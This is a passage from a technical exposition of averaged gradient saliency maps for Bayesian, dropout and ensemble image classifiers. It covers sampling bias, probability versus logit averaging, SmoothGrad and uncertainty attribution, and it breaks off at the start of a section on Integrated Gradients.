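$$A = \lVert \mathbb{E}[g_\theta] \rVert, \qquad B = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_\theta \rVert, \qquad R = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_\theta \rVert^2}.$$

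$A$ is the magnitude of the mean gradient, $B$ is the mean of the magnitudes and $R$ is their root mean square. The formula in the Uganda paper is $A$. *BayesGrad* (Akita, Nakago and colleagues, 2018), a method tested on molecules, uses $B$. The table shows all three for a pixel with a single channel and two equally likely draws.

| Derivatives in the two draws | Magnitude of the mean ($A$) | Mean magnitude ($B$) | Root mean square ($R$) |
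|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

In the second row, the two draws of the model respond to the pixel equally strongly but in opposite directions. The averaged prediction does not change, so zero is the correct value of $A$ for measuring the pixel's effect on that prediction. But $A$ would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the model uses the pixel, since both draws use it. $B$ answers that question by giving the response of a typical draw when each draw receives the small change that raises its output most, whereas $A$ applies the same change to all draws.

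$R$ also measures the response of individual draws, but it gives more weight to the draws that respond most. Its main attraction is that it splits exactly into an average effect and a disagreement. Write the derivative for channel $c$ as its mean plus a deviation, $g_{\theta c} = \bar g_c + e_{\theta c}$, where the deviation averages to zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[g_{\theta c}^2] = \bar g_c^2 + 2\bar g_c\,\mathbb{E}[e_{\theta c}] + \mathbb{E}[e_{\theta c}^2] = \bar g_c^2 + \operatorname{Var}(g_{\theta c}),$$

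because the middle term vanishes. Adding up over the channels gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_\theta \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar g \rVert^2 + \sum_{c=1}^{C} \operatorname{Var}(g_{\theta c}), \qquad\text{or}\qquad R^2 = A^2 + V,$$

where $V$ is the variance summed over channels. In the table's second row, this reads 0.25 = 0 + 0.25. The same identity is a standard tool in the theory of training, where the gradients are with respect to the weights and the randomness comes from the choice of training examples. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) uses it in that setting.

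The three summaries always come in the order $A \le B \le R$. The length of an average can't exceed the average of the lengths, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because $R^2 - B^2$ is the variance of the magnitude, which is never negative. When all draws agree, the three are equal. The gap between $A$ and $R$ depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio $r = A/\sqrt{V}$:

$$R = A\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{r^2}}.$$

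At $r = 3$, the two differ by about 5%, and the choice hardly matters. At $r = 0.5$, $R$ is 2.2 times $A$.

The directional value $d_\theta = \sum_c g_{\theta c}$ has a similar identity, $\mathbb{E}[d_\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[d_\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(d_\theta)$, but its variance includes the covariances between channels:

$$\operatorname{Var}(d_\theta) = \sum_{c}\operatorname{Var}(g_{\theta c}) + 2\sum_{c<c'}\operatorname{Cov}(g_{\theta c}, g_{\theta c'}).$$

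If the draws differ mainly on the contrast between two bands, the covariance is negative and most of the variation cancels in the sum. The directional map can then look stable from draw to draw even though the underlying gradients vary widely. If the draws differ on overall brightness, the covariances are positive and the directional map is the noisier one.

None of the three summaries shows how the draws differ. Bykov and colleagues point out that an average can hide several distinct ways of reaching a prediction. For a picture of trousers, they computed maps of absolute gradients from many dropout draws. An algorithm that sorted the maps by similarity found seven groups with visibly different patterns. Averaging all the draws merges these patterns into one map, which may not resemble the map of any single draw.

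### What happens with too few draws

In practice, an analyst has only $n$ draws, and their mean gradient $\hat g_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_{\theta_i}$ stands in for $\bar g$. Its expected value is exactly $\bar g$, so the directional map is unbiased: it contains noise, but the noise is as likely to push a pixel's value up as down on average. With independent draws, the variance of each channel's mean is the variance of one draw divided by $n$. Applying the identity above to $\hat g_n$ instead of to a single draw gives

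$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g_n \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar g \rVert^2 + \frac{V}{n}.$$

The squared magnitude is therefore too high by $V/n$ on average, and the excess is largest where the draws vary most. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) derives the same equation for training gradients, with the batch size in place of $n$.

Suppose a pixel has no effect on the averaged prediction, but its derivatives vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each of three channels, so that $V$ is 0.27. With 10 draws, its displayed magnitude is typically about 0.16 (the root mean square over repetitions of the whole computation). A second pixel has a true magnitude of 0.1, and all the draws agree on it, so the irrelevant pixel would usually be the brighter one. The irrelevant pixel's typical magnitude falls to 0.1 with 27 draws and to about 0.05 with 100.

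The excess shrinks at different speeds in different parts of the map. Where the true magnitude is zero, the displayed magnitude falls only with the square root of the number of draws. Where the true magnitude is well above the noise, an expansion of the square root gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g_n \rVert \approx \lVert \bar g \rVert + \frac{V - V_\parallel}{2n\,\lVert \bar g \rVert},$$

where $V_\parallel$ is the variance along the direction of $\bar g$. This excess is inversely proportional to $n$ itself. For a pixel with a true magnitude of 0.5 and the same noise as before, it is only about 0.02 with 10 draws. Sampling noise therefore does little to the bright parts of a magnitude map and mostly fills in the parts that should be dark. A reader might take the result for a model that pays a little attention to everything.

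The steepness of the model limits the total excess in the squared magnitudes. If no draw's output can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance between images, then the squared derivatives of each draw add up to at most $L^2$ over the whole image, and so do the variances of the derivatives. The excess, summed over all pixels, is therefore at most $L^2/n$, however many pixels there are. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* reports a similar bound for the gradients used in training. A bound on the total is of little use, though, if the effects of interest are themselves spread thinly over many pixels.

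An analyst can also remove the bias. Subtracting an estimate of $V/n$ from the squared magnitude gives

$$\widehat{A^2} = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(n\,\lVert \hat g_n \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert g_{\theta_i}\rVert^2\right) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} g_{\theta_i}\cdot g_{\theta_j}.$$

The first form is a special case of a correction from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* that compares gradients from small and large batches. The bias comes from multiplying a draw's noise by itself. The second form shows that the corrected estimate avoids this by multiplying only different draws, whose noise is independent. Computing the corrected estimate takes one extra running total, of the draws' squared magnitudes.

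The corrected value can be negative. For the two draws +0.5 and −0.5, it is −0.25. A squared magnitude can't be negative, so the natural choice is to display zero, which brings back a little of the upward bias. The estimate is also noisy because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* reduces this noise by averaging over many training steps. An analyst with one image can't do that, so the correction can supplement more draws but can't adequately replace them.

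This analysis assumes that the draws are a sample from a larger distribution. If a hospital averages the outputs of exactly five networks, those five networks are the whole model. The magnitude of their mean gradient is then exact for the hospital's prediction, and subtracting anything would make it wrong. The map is biased only when it is used as an estimate for all the networks that the training procedure might have produced. The analysis also assumes that the draws are independent. Methods that generate each draw by modifying the previous one produce correlated draws, so the excess shrinks more slowly than $V/n$.

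### Averaging probabilities or logits

For a single draw of a two-class model, the factor $p(1-p)$ leaves the pattern of the map unchanged. After averaging, it can change the pattern, because each draw has its own probability. Write $z_\theta$ for the difference between the two logits in draw $\theta$ and $p_\theta$ for the resulting probability. Then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[p_\theta]}{\partial x} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\,\frac{\partial z_\theta}{\partial x}\right].$$

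The averaged map is a weighted average of the draws' logit gradients. A draw with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, while one with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.0099, so the less certain draw counts about 25 times as much.

The weighting can reverse the sign of the map. Suppose that one draw has a probability of 0.5 and a logit derivative of +1, and that another has a probability of 0.99 and a logit derivative of −4. Averaging the probabilities gives a prediction of 0.745, whose derivative is

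$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.25 \times 1 - 0.0099 \times 4) \approx +0.11.$$

A different ensemble rule averages the logits before converting the result into a probability. With the same two draws, the averaged logit difference is 2.30 and the prediction is 0.91. The mean logit derivative is −1.5, and multiplying it by 0.91 × 0.09 gives a derivative of about −0.12. Raising the pixel therefore lowers this prediction, although it raises the one obtained by averaging probabilities. Each map is correct for its own predictor, so the analyst has to differentiate whichever average the system uses.

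This weighting makes sense for finding out what would change the averaged probability, since a draw at 0.99 has little room to move. It is less suitable for finding out what made the model confident, because the most confident draws contribute least. For this reason, Akita and colleagues take the gradient before the final conversion into a probability. They report that the conversion squashes the gradient, and that their method located the relevant part of a molecule less well when the gradient was taken after it. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025), a study of detectors for faked images, goes further. It computes a coarser map from an internal layer and multiplies each draw's contribution by the model's confidence, so a draw at 0.99 has about twice the explicit weight of one at 0.5. The result may be a reasonable summary of the confident draws, but it is not the gradient of the averaged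 probability.

With more than two classes, averaging raw logits can also leave arbitrary patterns in the map. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function to all of a network's logits changes the logit gradients but not the predictions. Each draw can have a different added function, and averaging removes the resulting patterns only if they happen to cancel. The averaged probability map does not contain these patterns, because the added functions leave each draw's probabilities unchanged.

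Disagreement between the draws also makes the averaged probability map fainter overall. Let $\bar p$ be the averaged probability. Since $\mathbb{E}[p_\theta^2] = \bar p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p_\theta)$,

$$\mathbb{E}[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)] = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \operatorname{Var}(p_\theta).$$

If half the draws give 0.01 and the other half 0.99, the averaged probability is 0.5, but the average weight is only 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for a single model that gives 0.5. No small change to the image would shift the average much, because every draw's probability is already close to 0 or 1. The average weight falls much less when the draws differ moderately. Jerzak and colleagues' map of uncertainty across Uganda has a scale marked from 0.05 to 0.15 for the standard deviation of the cluster probability. At an averaged probability of 0.5, even a standard deviation of 0.15 lowers the average weight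 by only 9%.

### Pixels that change the uncertainty

Gaussian process classification is simple enough that the averaged gradient can be worked out completely. It treats the score function as random. After training, the score $z$ for any input is approximately normal, with a mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ that depend on the input. The mean measures the evidence for the class, and the variance measures the uncertainty in the score. Baehrens and colleagues used such a model with the probit link in their work on chemicals. The probit link turns a score into a probability by $p = \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $\varepsilon$ is below $z$.

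The average over the score has an exact formula. Write $z = \mu + \sigma\eta$, where $\eta$ is another standard normal variable, independent of $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\bar p = \Pr(\varepsilon \le \mu + \sigma\eta) = \Pr(\varepsilon - \sigma\eta \le \mu) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

because $\varepsilon - \sigma\eta$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $1 + \sigma^2$. A larger variance pulls the averaged probability towards 0.5. Differentiating by the chain rule and the quotient rule gives the result of Baehrens and colleagues, in which $\varphi$ is the standard normal density:

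$$\frac{\partial \bar p}{\partial x} = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\,\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial x} \;-\; \frac{\mu}{2(1+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}\,\frac{\partial \sigma^2}{\partial x}\right].$$

The first term in the bracket is the pixel's effect on the evidence. The second is its effect on the model's uncertainty, and it can be large even when the first is zero. For example, an image with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ has a probability of 0.76. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the variance at a rate of 2 per unit without changing the mean score. The derivative of the probability with respect to that pixel is −0.11. The derivative is also −0.11 for a second pixel that lowers the mean score at a rate of 0.5 per unit and has no effect on the variance. The two pixels look identical on the map, although only the second counts as evidence against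 the class.

The sign of the uncertainty term depends on the current prediction. Raising the variance lowers the averaged probability of the class when $\mu > 0$ and increases it when $\mu < 0$. The term is zero at $\mu = 0$.

This result is consistent with the exchange of average and derivative, although no single draw has a variance to differentiate. Seitz (2022), in *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models*, explains the connection. In regression, the prediction is the score itself, so the average of the derivatives is simply the derivative of the mean score. In classification, the derivative of each draw is a product of two random quantities, a weight that depends on the score and the derivative of the score, and these are generally correlated. The link to the variance is the identity

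$$\frac{\partial \sigma^2}{\partial x} = 2\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(z, \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right).$$

If raising the pixel's value raises the scores of the high-scoring draws and lowers those of the low-scoring draws, the variance of the scores grows. The average has no exact formula under the more common logistic link, so Seitz approximates it with an expansion around the mean score and warns that this may be inaccurate for complicated posteriors.

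A similar split applies to any network, without normal distributions. For the two-class logistic model, let $w_\theta = p_\theta(1-p_\theta)$ be the weight of a draw. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

$$\frac{\partial \bar p}{\partial x} = \mathbb{E}[w_\theta]\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial z_\theta}{\partial x}\right] + \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(w_\theta, \frac{\partial z_\theta}{\partial x}\right).$$

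In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the first part is −0.19 and the covariance is +0.30, which add up to the +0.11 found above. The average evidence goes against the class, so the map is positive only because of the covariance. An analyst can plot the two parts as separate maps from the same draws by keeping a second running total. This seems well worth doing when the draws give very different probabilities, because the combined map doesn't show which part makes a pixel bright.

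Baehrens and colleagues observed a related effect far from their training data, where their model's predicted probability returns to 0.5. In a region where the model predicts the negative class, moving away from all the data therefore raises the probability of the positive class. In a two-dimensional example whose positive examples lay in a triangle, some gradients near the edge of the plot pointed away from the triangle. This happens both because the mean score returns to zero far from the data and because the variance grows there. The researchers considered the effect harmless, since these gradients were too short to see when drawn to scale and an analyst looking for the largest effects would ignore them. That reasoning depends on a common scale, but many published saliency maps stretch each image's values to fill the full colour range. For an image unlike anything in the training data,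 a stretched map would show these tiny gradients as brightly as any others.

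## Which randomness is averaged, and how the map is computed

The formulas for averaged maps hold for any kind of draw, but what the map means depends on what varies between draws. The draws can be samples from an approximate posterior, dropout patterns, separately trained networks or noisy copies of the image, and almost the same loop computes the map in each case.

### The sampling loop

The analyst first fixes the image $m$ and the output to differentiate, such as the probability of class $k$. The rest is mechanical:

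1. Set a running total to zero, with one entry for each channel of each pixel.
2. Sample a draw of the model.
3. Run the draw forward on $m$.
4. Run the backward pass from the chosen output to the image.
5. Add the derivatives, with their signs, to the running total.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are $n$ draws, then divide the total by $n$.
7. Merge each pixel's channels with the directional or the magnitude formula.

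Suppose two draws give the derivatives (0.4, −0.3, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.5, 0.1) at one pixel. Their mean is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so the directional value is 0.3 and the magnitude is 0.17. Merging the channels before averaging would give the same directional value but a magnitude of 0.53.

To use dropout in step 2, *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* (Dutta, Nizar and colleagues, 2024) first puts the network into evaluation mode, which switches off everything that happens only in training, and then turns only dropout back on. If the network stayed in training mode, some common layers would rescale their values using the other images processed at the same time, and the map would depend on those images too.

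The number of draws needed depends on how much the derivatives vary between draws. If a derivative has a standard deviation of $s$ across independent draws, reducing the typical error in its mean to $t$ takes $n = (s/t)^2$ draws. With $s = 0.3$ and $t = 0.03$, that is 100, the number that both Akita and colleagues and Bykov and colleagues used. If one forward and backward pass takes 0.05 seconds, 100 draws take 5 seconds. A map for another class can reuse the forward passes but needs its own backward passes.

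Software generates random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same draws. Reusing draws helps most in comparisons. Let $a$ and $b$ be one draw's outputs for two images. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(a - b) = \operatorname{Var}(a) + \operatorname{Var}(b) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(a, b),$$

and for similar images the covariance is usually large and positive if both use the same draws. Suppose an analyst checks a map by brightening one pixel by 0.01 and comparing the averaged probabilities, which vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.06. With 100 fresh draws for each image, the difference has a typical error of about 0.0085. Dividing by the step of 0.01 gives an error of 0.85 in the derivative, which makes the check useless. With the same 100 draws for both images, the error is about 0.03 if the derivative's standard deviation is 0.3.

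Fixing the random seed makes a map repeatable but doesn't make it more accurate. *causalimages*, the AI and Global Development Lab's R package for the Uganda method, has a tutorial that ranks images by confidence bounds on their cluster probabilities. The tutorial warns that the order may change from run to run because the bounds come from random sampling. Computing a second map with a different seed is an easy way to see how much of a pattern is sampling noise.

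### Discrete choices inside the model

Random weights cause no difficulty for the backward pass, because their distribution does not depend on the image. The software samples them, holds them fixed and differentiates. The situation is different if a layer samples a value $h$ from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation depend on the image. Treating $h$ as a fixed number would miss the image's influence on it. The remedy is reparameterization, which writes

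$$h = \mu(m) + \sigma(m)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The software holds $\varepsilon$ fixed and differentiates $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

A discrete choice jumps from one option to another, so this remedy does not work directly. Jerzak and colleagues describe a flexible version of their model in which the treatment effect within a cluster, $\tau_k(m)$, also depends on the image. If $P_k(m)$ is the probability of cluster $k$, the derivative of the expected effect is

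$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_k P_k\,\tau_k = \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial \tau_k}{\partial x} + \sum_k \tau_k\,\frac{\partial P_k}{\partial x}.$$

Sampling a cluster and differentiating its effect gives, on average, only the first sum and omits the second, which is the image's influence on the choice of cluster. For example, suppose two clusters have effects of 0.1 and 0.5 for every image, and increasing a pixel's value raises the probability of the second cluster at a rate of 0.2. The expected effect then rises at a rate of 0.08, but every sampled derivative is zero.

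With two clusters, the software can simply compute both sums. With 50 on-off choices there are about a quadrillion combinations, so it has to sample. A common solution replaces the hard choice with a soft one. It adds random noise $G_k$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each $\ln P_k$. Picking the largest result selects option $k$ with probability exactly $P_k$. The soft version instead gives every option a weight:

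$$y_k = \frac{e^{(\ln P_k + G_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(\ln P_j + G_j)/T}}.$$

At a low temperature $T$, nearly all the weight goes to one option, so the result is close to the real model, but the derivatives are noisy. At a high temperature, the derivatives are steadier, but the map describes a softened model that is not used for predictions. Jerzak and colleagues use reparameterization to pass gradients through the discrete choices in training. They do not need it for their maps, which use the cluster probability itself.

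### Randomness in the weights

Jerzak and colleagues approximate the posterior by variational inference. This method chooses a distribution $q$ from a simple family, often a separate normal distribution for each weight, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid \theta)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right).$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior. The averaged map explains the prediction averaged over $q$, not over the exact posterior. If $q$ is too narrow, the draws vary less than the data justify.

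The *causalimages* tutorial samples weights with the flipout estimator, using 10 Monte Carlo draws in training. Flipout gives every image in a batch its own version of the weights without sampling a full new set each time. For image $j$ it uses

$$W_j = \overline{W} + \Delta W \circ r_j s_j^\top,$$

where $\overline{W}$ is the mean, $\Delta W$ is one random perturbation shared by the batch, $r_j$ and $s_j$ are lists of random signs, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. A normal perturbation is equally likely to be positive or negative, so flipping signs does not change its distribution. In training, this helps the noise from different images to cancel. For a saliency map, an analyst can fill a batch with copies of one image and obtain many draws at once. But these draws share the sizes of their perturbations, so they are not independent, and it is safer to spread them over several batches.

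Monte Carlo dropout needs no new training if the network already has dropout layers. The designer usually sets the share of units to switch off, so this share, unlike the width of a posterior, is not determined by the data. If dropout acts only near the output, the sampled networks all detect the same edges and textures and differ only in how they combine them. Bykov and colleagues added a dropout layer after each of two early stages of a network that classifies tissue as cancerous or not. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) also uses DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of units.

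A deep ensemble requires a full training run for each draw. In a small demonstration, Dutta and colleagues trained 50 networks for the ensemble but only one for dropout, which they then ran 100 times. The separately trained copies can reach quite different solutions, while a single normal distribution describes variations on one solution. Averaging the weights of such copies is unsafe because the resulting network can compute a different function from any of them. For example, in a network that computes $w_1 w_2 x$, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give $x$, with slope 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives zero everywhere. For dropout, the network with mean weights is usable because it is the ordinary network with dropout off, and Bykov and colleagues use its map as their baseline. That map still generally differs from the map of the averaged prediction.

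NoiseGrad multiplies each trained weight by random noise. Bykov and colleagues report that its maps somewhat resemble those from a Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around the trained weights and makes it wide where changing them hardly worsens the fit. NoiseGrad's noise does not depend on how well the data determine each weight. With 10% noise, a weight of 2 varies by about 0.2 and a weight of 0.02 by about 0.002. The averaged map therefore explains networks close to the trained one, and the user chooses how close by setting the noise level.

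### Noise in the image

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, keeps the weights fixed and adds noise to the image. Define a blurred version of the model, $f_\sigma(m) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[f(m + \varepsilon)]$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every channel of every pixel. Exchanging average and derivative gives

$$\nabla f_\sigma(m) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\nabla f(m + \varepsilon)\right].$$

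The signed SmoothGrad map is thus the exact gradient of the blurred function. Blurring removes fine ripples. For $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the slope swings between −9 and 11, although the output stays within 0.01 of the line $y = x$. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies the ripple's slope by $e^{-50}$, which leaves a slope of 1.

SmoothGrad does not average over predictive uncertainty. It changes the map even for a network with fixed weights, which has no spread of predictions for a given image. Now suppose a model computes $wx$ and the posterior gives equal probability to $w = 1$ and $w = 3$. SmoothGrad applied to the model with $w = 1$ gives a slope of 1 at any noise level, while the averaged prediction has a slope of 2. An analyst can do both kinds of averaging by sampling new weights and new noise in every pass, which Akita and colleagues call BayesSmoothGrad.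 They consider added noise reasonable for photographs, which still look natural afterwards, but not for molecules, where a noisy atom no longer corresponds to any real one.

The open-source medical imaging toolkit MONAI includes SmoothGrad, with 25 noisy copies and a noise level of 15% of the image's brightness range as defaults. Its signed option returns the mean gradient. The default option squares the derivatives before adding them up and returns, for each channel,

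$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^2}.$$

This is the root mean square divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which is 5 for 25 copies. This scaling doesn't change the pattern, but raising the number of copies to 100 halves every value on average, so maps made with different numbers of copies are not comparable. The default map is also not the gradient of the blurred function, because squaring removes the signs.

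If the user does not specify a class, the MONAI code selects the class with the highest logit separately for each noisy copy. For an image near the boundary between two classes, the model might assign 15 copies to one class and 10 to the other. The average then mixes gradients of two different outputs and does not explain either one. Specifying the class avoids this problem.

### Averaging lengths instead of gradients

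BayesGrad samples weights by dropout and averages the lengths of the draws' gradients. Akita and colleagues designed it for small chemical data sets, where the weights can change considerably when a few training examples are added or removed. In the two-draw example above, BayesGrad gives 0.53, while averaging the gradients before taking the length gives 0.17. BayesGrad needs less memory because it keeps a running total of one number per pixel instead of one per channel. However, that total doesn't contain enough information to recover the sign or the gradient of the averaged prediction.

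Akita and colleagues needed signed values to separate the parts of a molecule that make it more soluble from those that make it less soluble, so they replaced the gradient's length with the sum of gradient times input. The order of averaging does not affect this sum.

Keeping both totals takes little extra work and gives a measure of agreement, the length of the mean gradient divided by the mean length of the gradients. This ratio is 1 when all draws have the same gradient and near 0 when the gradients cancel. In the example it is 0.33. Random gradients with no common direction still give roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ draws, or 0.1 for 100 draws, so values near that level are not evidence of agreement.

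### Summaries beyond the mean

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro compute one map per draw, then take the mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) at each pixel. They apply this to two other gradient methods, but it works equally well for plain gradients. The standard deviation measures how much the maps vary between draws. It approaches a fixed value as the number of draws grows, whereas the standard error of the mean shrinks towards zero. A caption should state which of the two a map shows.

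The coefficient of variation needs more caution because it can become very large where the mean is close to zero. Apart from the sign, it is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio. A background pixel with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.002 has a coefficient of 2. A pixel on the object with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 has a coefficient of 0.5, although its standard deviation is 125 times the background pixel's. Blanking out pixels whose mean and standard deviation are both very small would prevent most of the confusion.

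Bykov and colleagues prefer to summarise the draws with percentiles. Their intersection map shows the 5th percentile of the draws at each pixel, so a pixel is bright only if about 95% of the draws give it a high value. Their union map shows the 95th percentile, so a strong response in a small share of the draws is enough to make a pixel bright. They suggest the intersection for finding the tissue most likely to be cancerous, and the union for screening, where missing a small tumour would be worse than a false alarm. In photographs of horses that carried a watermark, the watermark stayed bright in the intersection map, so reliance on it was not limited to a few draws.

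For signed maps, the intersection finds only consistent positive effects. A pixel that lowers the output in every draw has a negative 5th percentile, so detecting consistent negative effects requires the 95th percentile. Computing percentiles also requires holding all the maps at once, while a standard deviation needs only two running totals. For a satellite image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, 100 merged maps take up about 420 megabytes. With 20 draws, the 5th percentile depends on only one or two of them.

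Like an average, a percentile map may not resemble any single draw. Two regions that are never bright in the same draw can both be bright in the union map. Clustering whole maps, as Bykov and colleagues did for the picture of trousers, keeps such alternatives separate. They used SpRAy, an algorithm first built to compare maps of many different images, and treated the share of draws in each cluster as the strength of that way of reaching the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls a principled framework for uncertainty in explanations an open problem, which includes deciding what the separate distribution for each input should mean. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of disturbances in electrical power signals, lists Bayesian versions of several other explanation methods.

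### Which pixels make the model uncertain

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro warn against confusing how uncertain an explanation is with an explanation of the prediction's uncertainty. Explaining the averaged prediction differs from both. Suppose four draws give probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. For each of three pixels, the table lists the derivatives of these probabilities in the same order. The last column gives the rate at which the variance of the prediction changes as the pixel brightens. This rate is twice the covariance between the probability and its derivative.

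| Pixel | Derivatives in the four draws | Mean | Standard deviation | Change in prediction variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| R | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only pixel P affects the averaged prediction. The effects of Q and R vary equally across draws, but brightening Q increases the spread of the predictions, while slightly brightening R leaves it unchanged.

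The terminology adds to the confusion. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) defines "uncertainty attribution" as the variance of each pixel's attribution across an ensemble. This is the square of the standard deviation column, and it cannot separate Q from R. Even for methods whose attributions add up to the prediction, this variance doesn't account for cancellation between pixels. If one network attributes +0.2 to one pixel and −0.2 to another, and a second network does the reverse, each pixel has a variance of 0.04 but the two predictions are identical.

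Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, instead divide up the uncertainty of the prediction itself. They measure it by entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. Entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\mathbb{E}[p_\theta]) = \underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[p_\theta]) - \mathbb{E}[H(p_\theta)]}_{\text{disagreement between draws}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p_\theta)]}_{\text{uncertainty within draws}}.$$

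If two draws give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the total predictive uncertainty is 0.69 nats, of which 0.37 comes from disagreement between the draws. If both draws give 0.5, the total is again 0.69, but none of it comes from disagreement. Disagreement reflects a lack of data, while the rest of the total reflects noise.

Differentiating the entropy with respect to the image seems the obvious next step, but Wang and colleagues point out that the gradients tend to vanish and leave scattered dots. The two-class case shows how bad this can get. For an averaged probability $\bar p$,

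$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x} = \ln\!\left(\frac{1-\bar p}{\bar p}\right)\frac{\partial \bar p}{\partial x},$$

which is zero at $\bar p = 0.5$. The map of total uncertainty is therefore blank exactly when the model is most uncertain.

Their method, UA-Backprop, passes shares of the uncertainty backwards instead. Entropy is a sum with one term per class, so the method first splits it among the classes. In each draw, it then passes each class's share to the logits, mostly to the logit of the same class. Finally, it spreads each logit's share over the pixels in proportion to a map of their importance for that logit, and averages the results over the draws. The pixel values add up to the total uncertainty.

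The shares add up to 1 at every step, so that total would be correct even if the division among pixels were wrong. The last step also uses each pixel's importance for a logit, not its effect on the uncertainty, so a clear stroke of a handwritten digit could receive a large share even if erasing it would make the model less certain. CLUE, one of the methods Wang and colleagues use for comparison, is more direct. It alters the image until the uncertainty falls and maps the difference, but it needs a second model that generates realistic images and a separate search for each image.

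Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, avoid sampling altogether. They train a single network to output an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes and convert it into beliefs $b_k$ and a remainder $u$, the vacuity, which measures missing evidence:

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1).$$

With two classes, evidence of 1 for each gives beliefs of 0.25 and a vacuity of 0.5. Evidence of 49 for each gives beliefs of 0.49 and a vacuity of 0.02. The predicted probability is 0.5 both times, but the network has little evidence in the first case and plenty of conflicting evidence in the second. Jeong and colleagues draw a map for each kind of uncertainty. For a photograph of a cat, the network's belief was 0.35 for cat and 0.37 for dog. The map of conflict was brightest on the face and upper body, where the two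 animals look alike.

The map of missing evidence is harder to interpret. At each pixel it equals 1 minus the belief-weighted sum of the classes' normalized attributions. A pixel with no attribution for any class therefore gets the maximum value of 1, even if the network is almost certain of its answer. A patch of plain sky would be marked as missing evidence, although the network may not need any evidence from it. The map of conflict can understate a conflict between separate objects, because it requires two classes to respond to the same pixel.

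Some methods of this kind do not use gradients. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) uses a second model to reconstruct each input feature and treats the reconstruction error as that feature's contribution to the uncertainty. A variant also accounts for how much the feature matters to the prediction, because an unusual value in a feature that the model does not use is no reason to doubt the prediction.

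## What a derivative cannot show about a model

Without sampling error, a saliency map gives the exact derivative of the prediction at one image. Readers usually want to know which pixels produced the prediction or what those pixels reveal about the place in the picture, and the derivative can badly mislead them on both questions. More draws reduce the noise in the map, but even infinitely many would leave most of these errors.

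### Flat regions and Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

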